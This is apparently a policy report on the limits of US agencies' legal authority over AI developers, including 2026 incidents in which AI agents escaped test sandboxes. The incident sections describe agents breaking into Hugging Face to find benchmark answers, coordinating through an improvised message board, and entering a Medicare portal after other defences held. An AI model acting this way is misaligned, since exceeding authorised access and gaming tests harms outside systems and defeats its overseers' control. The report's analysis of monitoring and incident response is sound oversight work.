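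To attribute an operation to a government, an investigator has to show that the accounts belonged to one group, that the group was in China, that it worked for a state agency, and that the agency ordered this particular operation. If each step is 90% likely once the previous ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66%. Each step would be "very likely" on ODNI's scale, but the conclusion would be only "likely". A company's records can best support the first two steps. Records of payments, working hours and choice of targets can suggest a link to the state, but a private contractor hoping to sell the stolen data might leave similar traces.

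An intelligence agency could strengthen the last two steps. If the NSA had intercepted a Chinese official assigning the targets, or found the stolen files on a ministry's computers, there would be little left to dispute. The agency could also learn more about intent, for which orders and internal discussions are the best evidence. Someone who breaks into a chemical manufacturer might want its formulas, or might want to be able to stop production during a war. Both aims require the same access at first, and the transcript of a hacking session may look identical. The agencies say in their 2026 assessment that China and Russia are positioning themselves in advance for attacks on American infrastructure, so wartime disruption is a realistic motive.

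The agency would also need Anthropic's help. If the company shared the account names, internet addresses and list of targets, analysts could search years of intercepted material for the same people. They might also discover that the group was running an open-weight model for other operations, which no company was monitoring.

The public doesn't know how much of this happened. The agencies left the operation out of the AI and cyber sections of the assessment they published four months later, and Gabbard chose the August extortion case as her example. These choices are weak evidence that they doubted Anthropic, since the public assessment is short and confirming an attribution can expose a source. But the public has only Anthropic's word for the most important claim in the case.

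### American models and foreign intelligence

The main weakness in all this work is that the most capable models are American. The agencies direct their satellites, intercepts and informants at foreign countries, their task under section 4(e) is to study foreign AI, and the law restricts what they may collect about Americans. A well-placed analyst may therefore know more about a laboratory in Hangzhou than about one in San Francisco.

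In April 2026, less than a month after the agencies finished their survey of the coming year's threats, the American company Anthropic made the most important announcement of the spring about AI and hacking. An official who had relied on the survey to learn how AI might soon change hacking would have been poorly prepared for it. This was not exactly a failure by the agencies, since nobody had asked them to forecast what Anthropic would announce.

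Analysts have also lacked good access to the models themselves, and it is difficult to judge a foreign model well without regular experience of the best ones. In section 4(a) of NSPM-11, the White House gave the agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules and close "the capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. That gap meant that in June 2026 an intelligence analyst often had worse AI at work than at home.

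US agencies can gather information about foreign AI models without the developer's agreement, and they can compare what a foreign company says with what they have intercepted. American developers have to agree before they share information about their models, and the agencies mostly have to trust what they are told or test the model.

Knowing what American laboratories have is useful even to an analyst who studies only China. If Chinese models follow American ones by a fairly steady interval, the best guide to what China will have next year is what American laboratories have now. CAISI puts the lag at eight months, which would give China a model comparable to Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, in early December. Other measures suggest a shorter lag. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, three months after Mythos Preview did, although only once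 in ten attempts. An analyst who knew what American developers had in training could extend such forecasts by several months. The NSA has seen some unreleased models, but nobody has said publicly whether its findings reach the analysts who write about China.

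## When AI agents leave their test environments

In the summer of 2026 it became clear that American developers did not always know what their own models were doing. AI agents are models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves. Developers test them in closed environments, often called sandboxes, which are supposed to keep them away from other people's computers. Agents from several companies left their sandboxes and entered outside systems. They were trying to finish tasks their developers had given them, not working for a thief or a foreign spy.

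### The incidents of summer 2026

The public first learned of the best-known case from its victim, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. Less than a week later, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026).

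Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed that an agent had also accessed four other services.

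OpenAI may have missed a chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board they had improvised. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study the risks of advanced models, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) noted. The June alert and the decision to carry on fell outside those dates.

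Other companies had similar incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, names Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as OpenAI, and links to reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that Meta's AI breached an outside firm. Forlini (2026) reported on 16 October, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, that OpenAI had disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

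Nobody knows how many incidents there have been in total. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) gives a range from hundreds to possibly "tens of thousands" of incidents that OpenAI's staff did not detect for months. This range is hard to interpret because a failed attempt to reach a website and a theft of private data might each count as one incident.

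### The Australian Medicare portal

The best-documented case is in Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from them. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the public models' usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into a Medicare statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme.

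| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August (at the latest) | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach | 92 |

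The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or login details, so the direct harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was still angry. He described the breach in a speech at the UN in late September and complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious about the delay.

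Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach. If the law had required OpenAI to notify the agency within three days of discovery, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The agent would still have entered and left the portal 57 days before anyone in Canberra heard about it. Only better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the time before discovery.

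There was also a delay on the Australian side, because OpenAI wrote to an address for tips from the public and the message sat for almost 36 hours until the team's daily check. A company that has broken into a government system should phone someone, and governments that expect more of these calls need a phone line staffed at night. Australia has its own guidance for developers, *Securing AI testing environments*, and its government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

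### The joint guidance of October 2026

The Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI), the NSA and CISA wrote the main American guidance together, despite the fight in the spring over who should test models. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October, lists ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

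The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they think it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA (2026) urges all organisations that use "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, to adopt the practices. That seems too broad, because practices such as halting training runs don't apply to, for example, an insurance office that uses a chatbot.

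The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident" for significant actions that nobody told an agent to take and that break its operator's limits. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. If a criminal uses hidden instructions to trick an agent into an attack, the agencies regard the agent's actions as instructed, so the trick does not count as the main cause of a control incident. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that could easily have become an incident. By these definitions, the activity that OpenAI's staff found on 27 June was probably already a control incident, ten days before the period that METR and Redwood examined.

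The agencies broadly want developers to limit what an agent can reach, watch what it does and be able to stop it quickly. Their less familiar advice is that companies should decide in advance how to grade the severity of an incident, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report a problem. Companies should also write shutdown policies, which set out when to take a model or a test offline. Johnson adds that executives should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should know the risks before they decide.

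This would have helped in June, when the decision to let the test continue fell to whoever was on call. An engineer in that position must weigh a vague danger against the certain disruption of stopping a colleague's work, probably in a hurry. A written rule that unauthorised communication between agents stops the test would remove most of that pressure, and an informed executive could then decide whether to restart it. The guidance leaves a common severity scale for future work, so until the agencies produce one, OpenAI and Google may mean different things by "critical".

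The guidance also recommends independent external auditors, but their independence depends on who sets the terms of the audit. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. METR could publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements covered other parts of the work. Critics ask why AI companies rely on small research groups instead of established incident response firms. A response firm would probably be better at tracing an intrusion, and METR at studying the model, so a serious investigation needs both. The investigators should be able to choose which dates to examine.

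### What cybersecurity expertise covers

CISA and the NSA know a great deal about four parts of such an incident. They can advise on which systems an agent can reach and with whose passwords. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot break into a Medicare portal, whatever it is trying to do. The agencies also know how to detect an intruder, contain the damage and preserve the evidence, and warn other possible victims.

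The volume of runs makes detection harder than usual. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If there were two billion, and a person needed five minutes to read each one, reading them all would take about 83,000 working years. Painter told Congress that companies therefore leave much of the monitoring to other AI systems. If software picked one run in every thousand for a person to read, the reading would take 83 working years, which a large company could manage. But the software might miss the runs that matter. Experts told CyberScoop that a combination of AI, human oversight and technical controls works best.

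Security experts can say much less about why the agent did it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks.

The Medicare case shows why the cause matters. The defences at the Institute of Health and Welfare held, and the agent looked for another way to get the data. Services Australia can repair its portal, but an agent with the same tendencies may try a third agency. To protect everyone by security alone, officials would have to make sure that every website an agent might try can withstand its attacks.

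This behaviour has several possible explanations, each with its own remedy. During training, the developer may have rewarded the model for getting results without noticing that it sometimes cheated, in which case the rewards need to change. The model may have had no acceptable way to say that a task was impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses both possibilities, describing the second as "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Or perhaps nobody clearly told the agent which systems were off limits. To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to run the same task many times, changing one thing at a time, and measure how often the agent breaks the rules. This is a machine learning experiment, and experience in tracing foreign hackers gives no particular advantage in running it.

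It is also hard to tell whether retraining has worked. Suppose 10,000 incidents occurred in two billion runs, or one in 200,000. A tester who ran the model 1,000 times would have only about a 0.5% chance of seeing one, so a clean result would mean very little. A 95% chance would require roughly 600,000 runs. Testers can do better by focusing on the kinds of task that caused trouble before. If the old model broke the rules in one run in a hundred on those tasks, it would complete 300 runs without a violation only about 5% of the time. So 300 clean runs from the new model would be fairly good evidence of improvement, unless it had learned to recognise the test.

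Some incidents would hardly look like security problems. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first case before the White House's Super Intelligence Force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. An agent can do that through an ordinary web form, and a monitor that looks for break-ins might not flag it. The joint guidance allows for this by defining a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its data. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident that need not involve hacking.

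Other official bodies have noticed the same gap. Japan AISI, Japan's AI safety institute, argues that standard incident response does not adequately handle AI systems when nobody can observe the reasons for their decisions. It adds that an operator who cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down far more than necessary. In the United States, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, before most of the summer's cases came to light. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists next steps that include updating its standard incident response guidelines and working out which responsibilities belong to developers, deployers and users.

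There is a reasonable argument that attention to agents' motives is a distraction. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told a House committee in December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people built the sandboxes, issued the passwords and started the runs. Chilson is right about responsibility, and probably right that more careful companies would have avoided most of the summer's incidents. But sandboxes are temporary, because customers want agents that can use the internet, email and company accounts. Those agents have to respect limits that no technical barrier enforces.

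### Proposals for reporting and investigation

The Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies in mid-October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, one of its leaders, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave itself until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The White House said the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the warning carried no stated penalty, although companies will remember the export-control order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

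Two days before that meeting, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had written to the administration asking for CAISSI to take the lead in writing measurable safety standards, including standards for the environments in which companies train and test models. According to Johnson, they also want CAISSI and the Energy Department's laboratories to test models for attempts to escape a sandbox and other "autonomous rule-breaking behavior". Such testing would go well beyond the hacking benchmark in the June order, because it would cover what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack. It would also need much more money than CAISSI's $10 million a year.

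CyberScoop has reported on a bill to create a federal body that would investigate hacks by AI systems. The National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model, since it investigates plane crashes and publishes its findings but does not regulate airlines. An equivalent for AI could have asked OpenAI why the test continued after 27 June, without waiting for the company to invite it or choose the dates. It would need legal power to demand records, or it would be in much the same position as METR.

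The House Oversight Committee took up the incidents on 2 December. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require companies to test their most powerful models for hacking skills before release and to report serious incidents to federal regulators. In November, two Democrats and a Republican had introduced an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks or face civil penalties.

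Republicans at the hearing preferred to start with existing law. Eric Burlison of Missouri mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and warned that a regulation written over two or three years may be out of date by the time it takes effect. That warning is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it hardly applies to a duty to report a break-in. The fraud act requires intent to access a computer without permission, and in many of these cases no person had that intent. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has suggested changing the act to make developers criminally liable for what their agents do.

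### Who could compel a report today

No federal agency has a general power to make an AI developer report that its agent has entered someone else's system. CISA can give orders only to civilian federal agencies, and the NSA and CAISI depend on the companies' cooperation. Federal law on reporting cyberattacks mainly covers the organisations attacked, not the owner of the agent responsible. California and the European Union have their own reporting rules, which US federal agencies do not enforce.

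Several bodies can demand information in a particular case. A congressional committee can subpoena a company. Prosecutors can obtain records if they suspect a crime, though intent complicates that here. The Federal Trade Commission, which Chilson wants to be more active against deceptive AI products, can demand documents when it investigates a company. An agency that buys AI can also write a duty to report into the contract. All of these except the contract depend on somebody first suspecting that something has happened, and nobody at Services Australia suspected anything for 83 days.

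If Congress creates a duty to report, it will have to decide when the deadline starts. Starting it at discovery is fair to companies, which cannot report what they do not know, but it also gives them a reason not to look. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach by reviewing its old runs, and a less careful competitor that never checked would have had nothing to report. The law would therefore have to require companies to keep records of their agents' runs and search them regularly, and an outside body would need to check that they do.

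## Where their legal authority ends

A US agency needs authority from Congress before it can make a private company do something. Congress has given CISA, the NSA and the DNI strong powers over government networks and foreign targets, but very few over an American company that builds or sells a model. The government has other ways to pressure AI developers, but most belong to other departments or work only on companies that want to sell to the government.

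### What CISA can order

Congress set out CISA's duties in its founding statute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018. The agency leads national programmes on cyber defence, coordinates with companies and other governments, and gives technical help to infrastructure operators "upon request". Most of its dealings with the private sector are voluntary. A hospital, for example, can ask CISA to scan its network, but it can also decline a scan or choose not to act on the results.

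Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, CISA used to inspect plants that held dangerous chemicals and could fine them for poor security. Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023. Congress could give CISA similar regulatory powers over AI developers, but it has never done so.

CISA's power to issue binding operational directives comes from section 3553 of title 44 of the US Code. The statute, published on GovInfo, defines such a directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. Section 3553 excludes national security systems. This law therefore covers an AI model only as software on a civilian federal network.

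A directive to federal agencies can still hurt a company. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian firm, because it feared the Russian government could exploit the software. CISA could do the same to a chatbot that leaked documents or contained a backdoor. It would have trouble justifying a directive against a chatbot that gave bad medical advice, since the advice doesn't endanger federal information. Even under a directive, the company could keep selling its product to customers the directive didn't cover.

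CISA also has a narrow subpoena power, which Congress added in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021. If CISA's scanners find a serious flaw in a water pump's controller on the internet but can see only its internet address, CISA can make the internet provider identify the owner so that it can warn them. The power covers equipment of the kind used in critical infrastructure and excludes personal devices. CISA cannot use it to demand an AI company's test results, and the pump's owner has no duty to fix the flaw after the warning.

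### Incident reports and shared warnings

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will give CISA its broadest power over private companies once the law's rules take effect. Covered infrastructure operators will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours. If CISA thinks a company has failed to report, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can go to court.

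CISA proposed its incident reporting rules in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for a final version. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many companies asked for a narrower rule with less paperwork. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note by the law firm Wiley, describes the White House review as an opportunity for last-minute lobbying, so the final scope is uncertain.

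Under the 2024 proposal, a large AI developer would probably have to report a break-in at its own company, because information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and the proposal covers most large companies in them. The theft of a model's weights would surely be a serious incident. But the duty to report falls on the victim, so if a developer's agent entered a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened. If a model lied to its developer's staff, the developer would not have to report it.

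The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies choose whether to share signs of a cyberattack or defences against one. It protects those that do from antitrust claims, public records requests and certain lawsuits. The law covers technical information, such as a software flaw or the address of an attacker's server. A report that a model deceives people would not ordinarily qualify, so a developer would share it without these protections.

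Congress has passed short extensions of the 2015 law, one of which was due to end on 11 December 2026. In November, three dozen business groups asked for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Banks and utilities were among the industries that wanted the renewal in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted on a provision on free speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

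On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law until 19 March 2027. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) notes that the law has already lapsed a handful of times in two years. A company's lawyers can't easily approve a long-term arrangement with Gold Eagle, the government's vulnerability clearinghouse, when the legal protection may lapse every few months. Paul is about to lose the chairmanship, which may make a longer renewal easier.

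### Foreign intelligence and Americans

The National Security Act of 1947 is the basic law of the intelligence agencies. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations and people. The act also denies the CIA any "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers". Congress included this ban because it did not want a secret police force, and later laws kept the foreign intelligence agencies away from domestic regulation for the same reason.

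Since 2004 the act has also given the DNI the job of setting the intelligence community's "objectives, priorities, and guidance". The DNI can tell the agencies to study Chinese chip factories and can influence their budgets, but the act does not let the DNI give orders to an American company. The DNI also leads the Super Intelligence Force, but a president cannot expand an official's statutory powers by appointing them to a task force.

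According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the task force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The deadline presumably builds on the September accord, which included audits and which Mascellino describes as voluntary. No statute lets the DNI require developers to hire auditors, so a company could miss the deadline without breaking the law, though it might worry about how the White House would respond.

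The NSA can give security orders only inside the government. Counsel Stack's *National security systems* reproduces the statute that makes each agency head responsible for that agency's classified and military systems. A 2022 presidential memorandum lets the NSA Director issue binding directives for those systems, much as CISA does for civilian ones. If a model on a classified network had a dangerous flaw, the NSA could order agencies to disconnect it but could not order the developer to fix the version sold to the public.

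Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, sets the main rules for collecting information about "United States persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, except companies that a foreign government directs and controls, so it includes OpenAI and Anthropic. An intelligence agency may collect and keep information about them only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country for the purpose of "acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons".

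The NSA may not intercept messages between researchers in San Francisco to learn when their next model will be ready, but it may accept the same information if the company offers it, because the order permits collection with consent. The voluntary framework therefore has a legal purpose as well as a political one. A developer that lends the NSA an unreleased model consents to an examination that the agency would otherwise find very hard to justify.

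The rules are looser when a foreign government is involved. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government can wiretap an American in the United States if a court finds probable cause that the person is working for a foreign power. An engineer who secretly passed model weights to a foreign intelligence service would be a plausible target. The NSA may also learn about an American company while listening to foreigners, for example if two Chinese officers discuss a plan to break into Anthropic. It can keep and share that information, within rules that protect the identities of Americans.

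Section 702 of the same act is the closest thing the NSA has to a compulsory power over AI companies. It lets the government make American communications providers hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024, and it may well now cover a company that stores its customers' chatbot conversations. If so, the NSA could read what a suspected hacker in Shanghai typed into the chatbot. It could not use section 702 to obtain the model, its weights or its test results. Matishak reports that senators may include a renewal of section 702 in a large year-end package of bills.

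AI could make lawful collection more intrusive, because a model can search more messages than human analysts would ever have time to read. In NSPM-11, the White House forbids the agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little because the law already bound them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's language on civil liberties "lip service". The older limits in EO 12333 and the surveillance act still apply, but presidents and lawmakers wrote them on the assumption that people would read the messages.

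### Two limits in the text

Two provisions that look like firm limits on what the government can do to AI models are rules for interpreting a text. Each leaves the government considerable room to act.

Section 3(c) of EO 14409 provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. The NSA therefore cannot treat the benchmark or the voluntary framework, both of which come from section 3, as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the language in section 3(c).

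But the words "this section" apply only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves every power that departments already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models. That was hard to reconcile with the spirit of section 3(c), but it did not violate the text. The clause also gave up little presidential power, because an executive order alone probably could not have created a licensing system for private companies. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court held that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution.

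Section 6603 of the annual defence act of December 2025 gives the intelligence community two new duties. It must apply its AI policies to public models that it runs on classified systems, and set standards for testing models. The section adds that nothing in those two subsections shall be construed "to authorize an officer or employee of the intelligence community" to direct vendors to alter models in favour of particular viewpoints. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, a page in an online archive of AI laws, summarises this as a prohibition, which is stronger than the full text on the same page.

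This restriction applies only to officers and employees of intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the DNI's office, and only when they rely on these two subsections. An NSA official could not, for example, cite the duty to test models for "fairness" as authority to make a vendor change a model's politics. Section 6603 would not remove any other legal basis the official had. Congress also wrote that the new subsections do not "apply to, limit, restrict, or otherwise affect" any agency outside the intelligence community. The restriction therefore does not cover CISA, the Commerce Department, the civilian parts of the White House or the companies themselves.

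The restriction also covers only viewpoints, so it probably would not stop an intelligence officer from asking a company to make its model refuse to write exploits. The officer would still need the company's agreement.

Unlike the restriction, the testing duty in section 6603 deals with behaviour. The standards must cover safety, fairness, transparency and trustworthiness, in proportion to risk. Section 6602 also requires agency heads to track how the AI systems they buy or build perform. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls the scheme threadbare compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance. Still, an intelligence agency considering a chatbot for its own use has good legal grounds for asking whether the chatbot lies, but the law does not require it to check on behalf of the public.

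### The government as a customer

A government agency buying a model can set conditions that a regulator could impose only if a law allowed it. The Department of War, for example, can require in a contract that a model run without an internet connection, and any company that objects can decline to bid.

Such conditions can change a model for everyone, even though no agency has regulated it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $300 million a year from agencies that want its model to answer more questions about weapons. It could maintain a separate government version for $40 million a year, or change its only version for $5 million and lose some customers who preferred the old behaviour. If those customers are worth less than $35 million a year, changing the model for everyone is cheaper.

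The federal government has already used its purchases to shape what models say. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Their contracts must let the government charge a vendor for the cost of removing a model that breaks these rules. The order permits exceptions for national security systems. A vendor that finds it cheaper to train one model than two will give all its customers a model that follows the government's idea of neutrality.

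NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to enforce this condition through "contractual clauses or other means". The condition is hard to meet with a model that runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer can always switch it off, so it favours copies on government hardware. Because material changes need approval, a developer who discovers a dangerous fault may have to ask permission before repairing the government's copy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects the memorandum's four pillars to become contract requirements, and advises AI providers to watch for them.

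The memorandum also gives the DNI power over AI companies. Under section 3(b), the DNI must direct agencies to end contracts for intelligence systems with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. The Secretary of War has the same duty for military systems. The duty extends to subcontractors, so a cloud company that resells a model to the CIA could lose that business because of what the model's developer did.

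A company can't easily know what conduct would count, because section 2 mostly tells government bodies how to use AI, and section 3(b) does not require the offending conduct to be related to the contract. Ordinary contract law gives the company some protection. If an agency ends a contract for its own convenience, it normally pays for the work done so far. If it claims that the company defaulted, it has to show a failure to perform, and the company can challenge that in court. The Constitution also offers some protection, since the Supreme Court held in 1996 that a government generally may not end a contract to punish the contractor for speaking on public matters.

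Agencies can also exclude a company as a supply chain risk. The military's power to do this, in section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The official who uses it must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under a separate 2018 law, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order civilian agencies to exclude or remove a product, and the DNI can issue such orders for the intelligence community.

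These laws suit cases where a foreign supplier might plant a backdoor. They are much less suited to an American company that refuses some of the military's terms, and whether they fit such a company was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An exclusion formally applies only to government work, so an excluded company may still sell to the public. But a contractor that wants to keep its military business may drop the excluded model everywhere.

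### Export controls

The Commerce Department's control over exports is the strongest of the indirect powers, because it applies even when a company wants nothing from the government. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Commerce can tell a single company that it now needs a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter.

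Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June 2026. It covered any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig points out that such an order makes AI companies consider how to check their users' nationality. Most online services have never asked for this information, which helps explain why Anthropic shut out all its customers. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites a Bloomberg report. Anyone who wilfully breaks the export law can face up to 20 years in prison.

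The legal basis is still somewhat unclear. Just Security guessed, before anyone had seen the letter, that Commerce was using its power over exports that may help someone build weapons of mass destruction. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* instead cites section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, on emerging and foundational technologies. HEAL Security is not a strong source, but the citation is plausible because that section mentions interim controls by notice to a particular person. A court may never settle the matter, because Congress exempted most decisions under the export law from the usual judicial review of agency action.

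Anthropic said that the government sent the letter because it was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and that the ones at issue were minor and common to other models. If Anthropic's account is right, a federal department forced a model off the market partly because of how it behaved when users tried to misuse it, which CISA and the NSA could not have done.

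Two weeks later Commerce let a list of named partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a "blunt tool". They are blunt because the law governs who receives a technology. Commerce can keep a model from foreigners, but it has no clear power under this law to make a company train a more honest model, or to stop the company from selling a dangerous model to Americans whose nationality has been verified. Export controls also generally do not apply to software its developer has already published for anyone to download.

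### Five test cases

The limits are easier to see in particular cases. The table assumes that the developer is American in every case but the last.

| Case | CISA | NSA | DNI | Who else has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a teenager | No role | No role | No role | Courts, the Federal Trade Commission, states |
| A lending model is biased | No role unless an intruder altered the model | No role | No role | Financial regulators, the Justice Department, states |
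| A model deceives its developer in internal tests | Can publish advice | Can test the model if the developer agrees | Can raise the matter through the task force | The Commerce Department's testing centre (by agreement), California, the European Union |
| Thieves steal a model's weights | Can help the developer respond | Can look for foreign thieves and warn the developer | Can set intelligence priorities | FBI, Justice Department, Commerce, Treasury |
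| Attackers use a foreign open-weight model | Can help victims and make civilian agencies remove the model | Can spy on attackers abroad | Can set intelligence priorities | FBI, Justice Department, Commerce, Treasury, Cyber Command |

Suppose a companion chatbot, working exactly as its developer built it, encourages a 15-year-old user to self-harm. Nobody has broken into anything, so CISA has no system to defend. The NSA could not properly collect the conversations, because the teenager and the company are both US persons. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use such chatbots. State attorneys general can bring cases, and the parents can sue. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who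 express suicidal thoughts. Apart from such state rules, most of these powers can be used only after the harm, and none of the federal ones requires anyone to approve the chatbot beforehand.

In the second case, a bank uses a model that turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to the bank whatever software it uses and requires it to tell rejected applicants the main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the bank regulators and the Justice Department all enforce the Act. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes without proof of intent, which makes state enforcement more important. Three months later, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest that covered its AI lending model.

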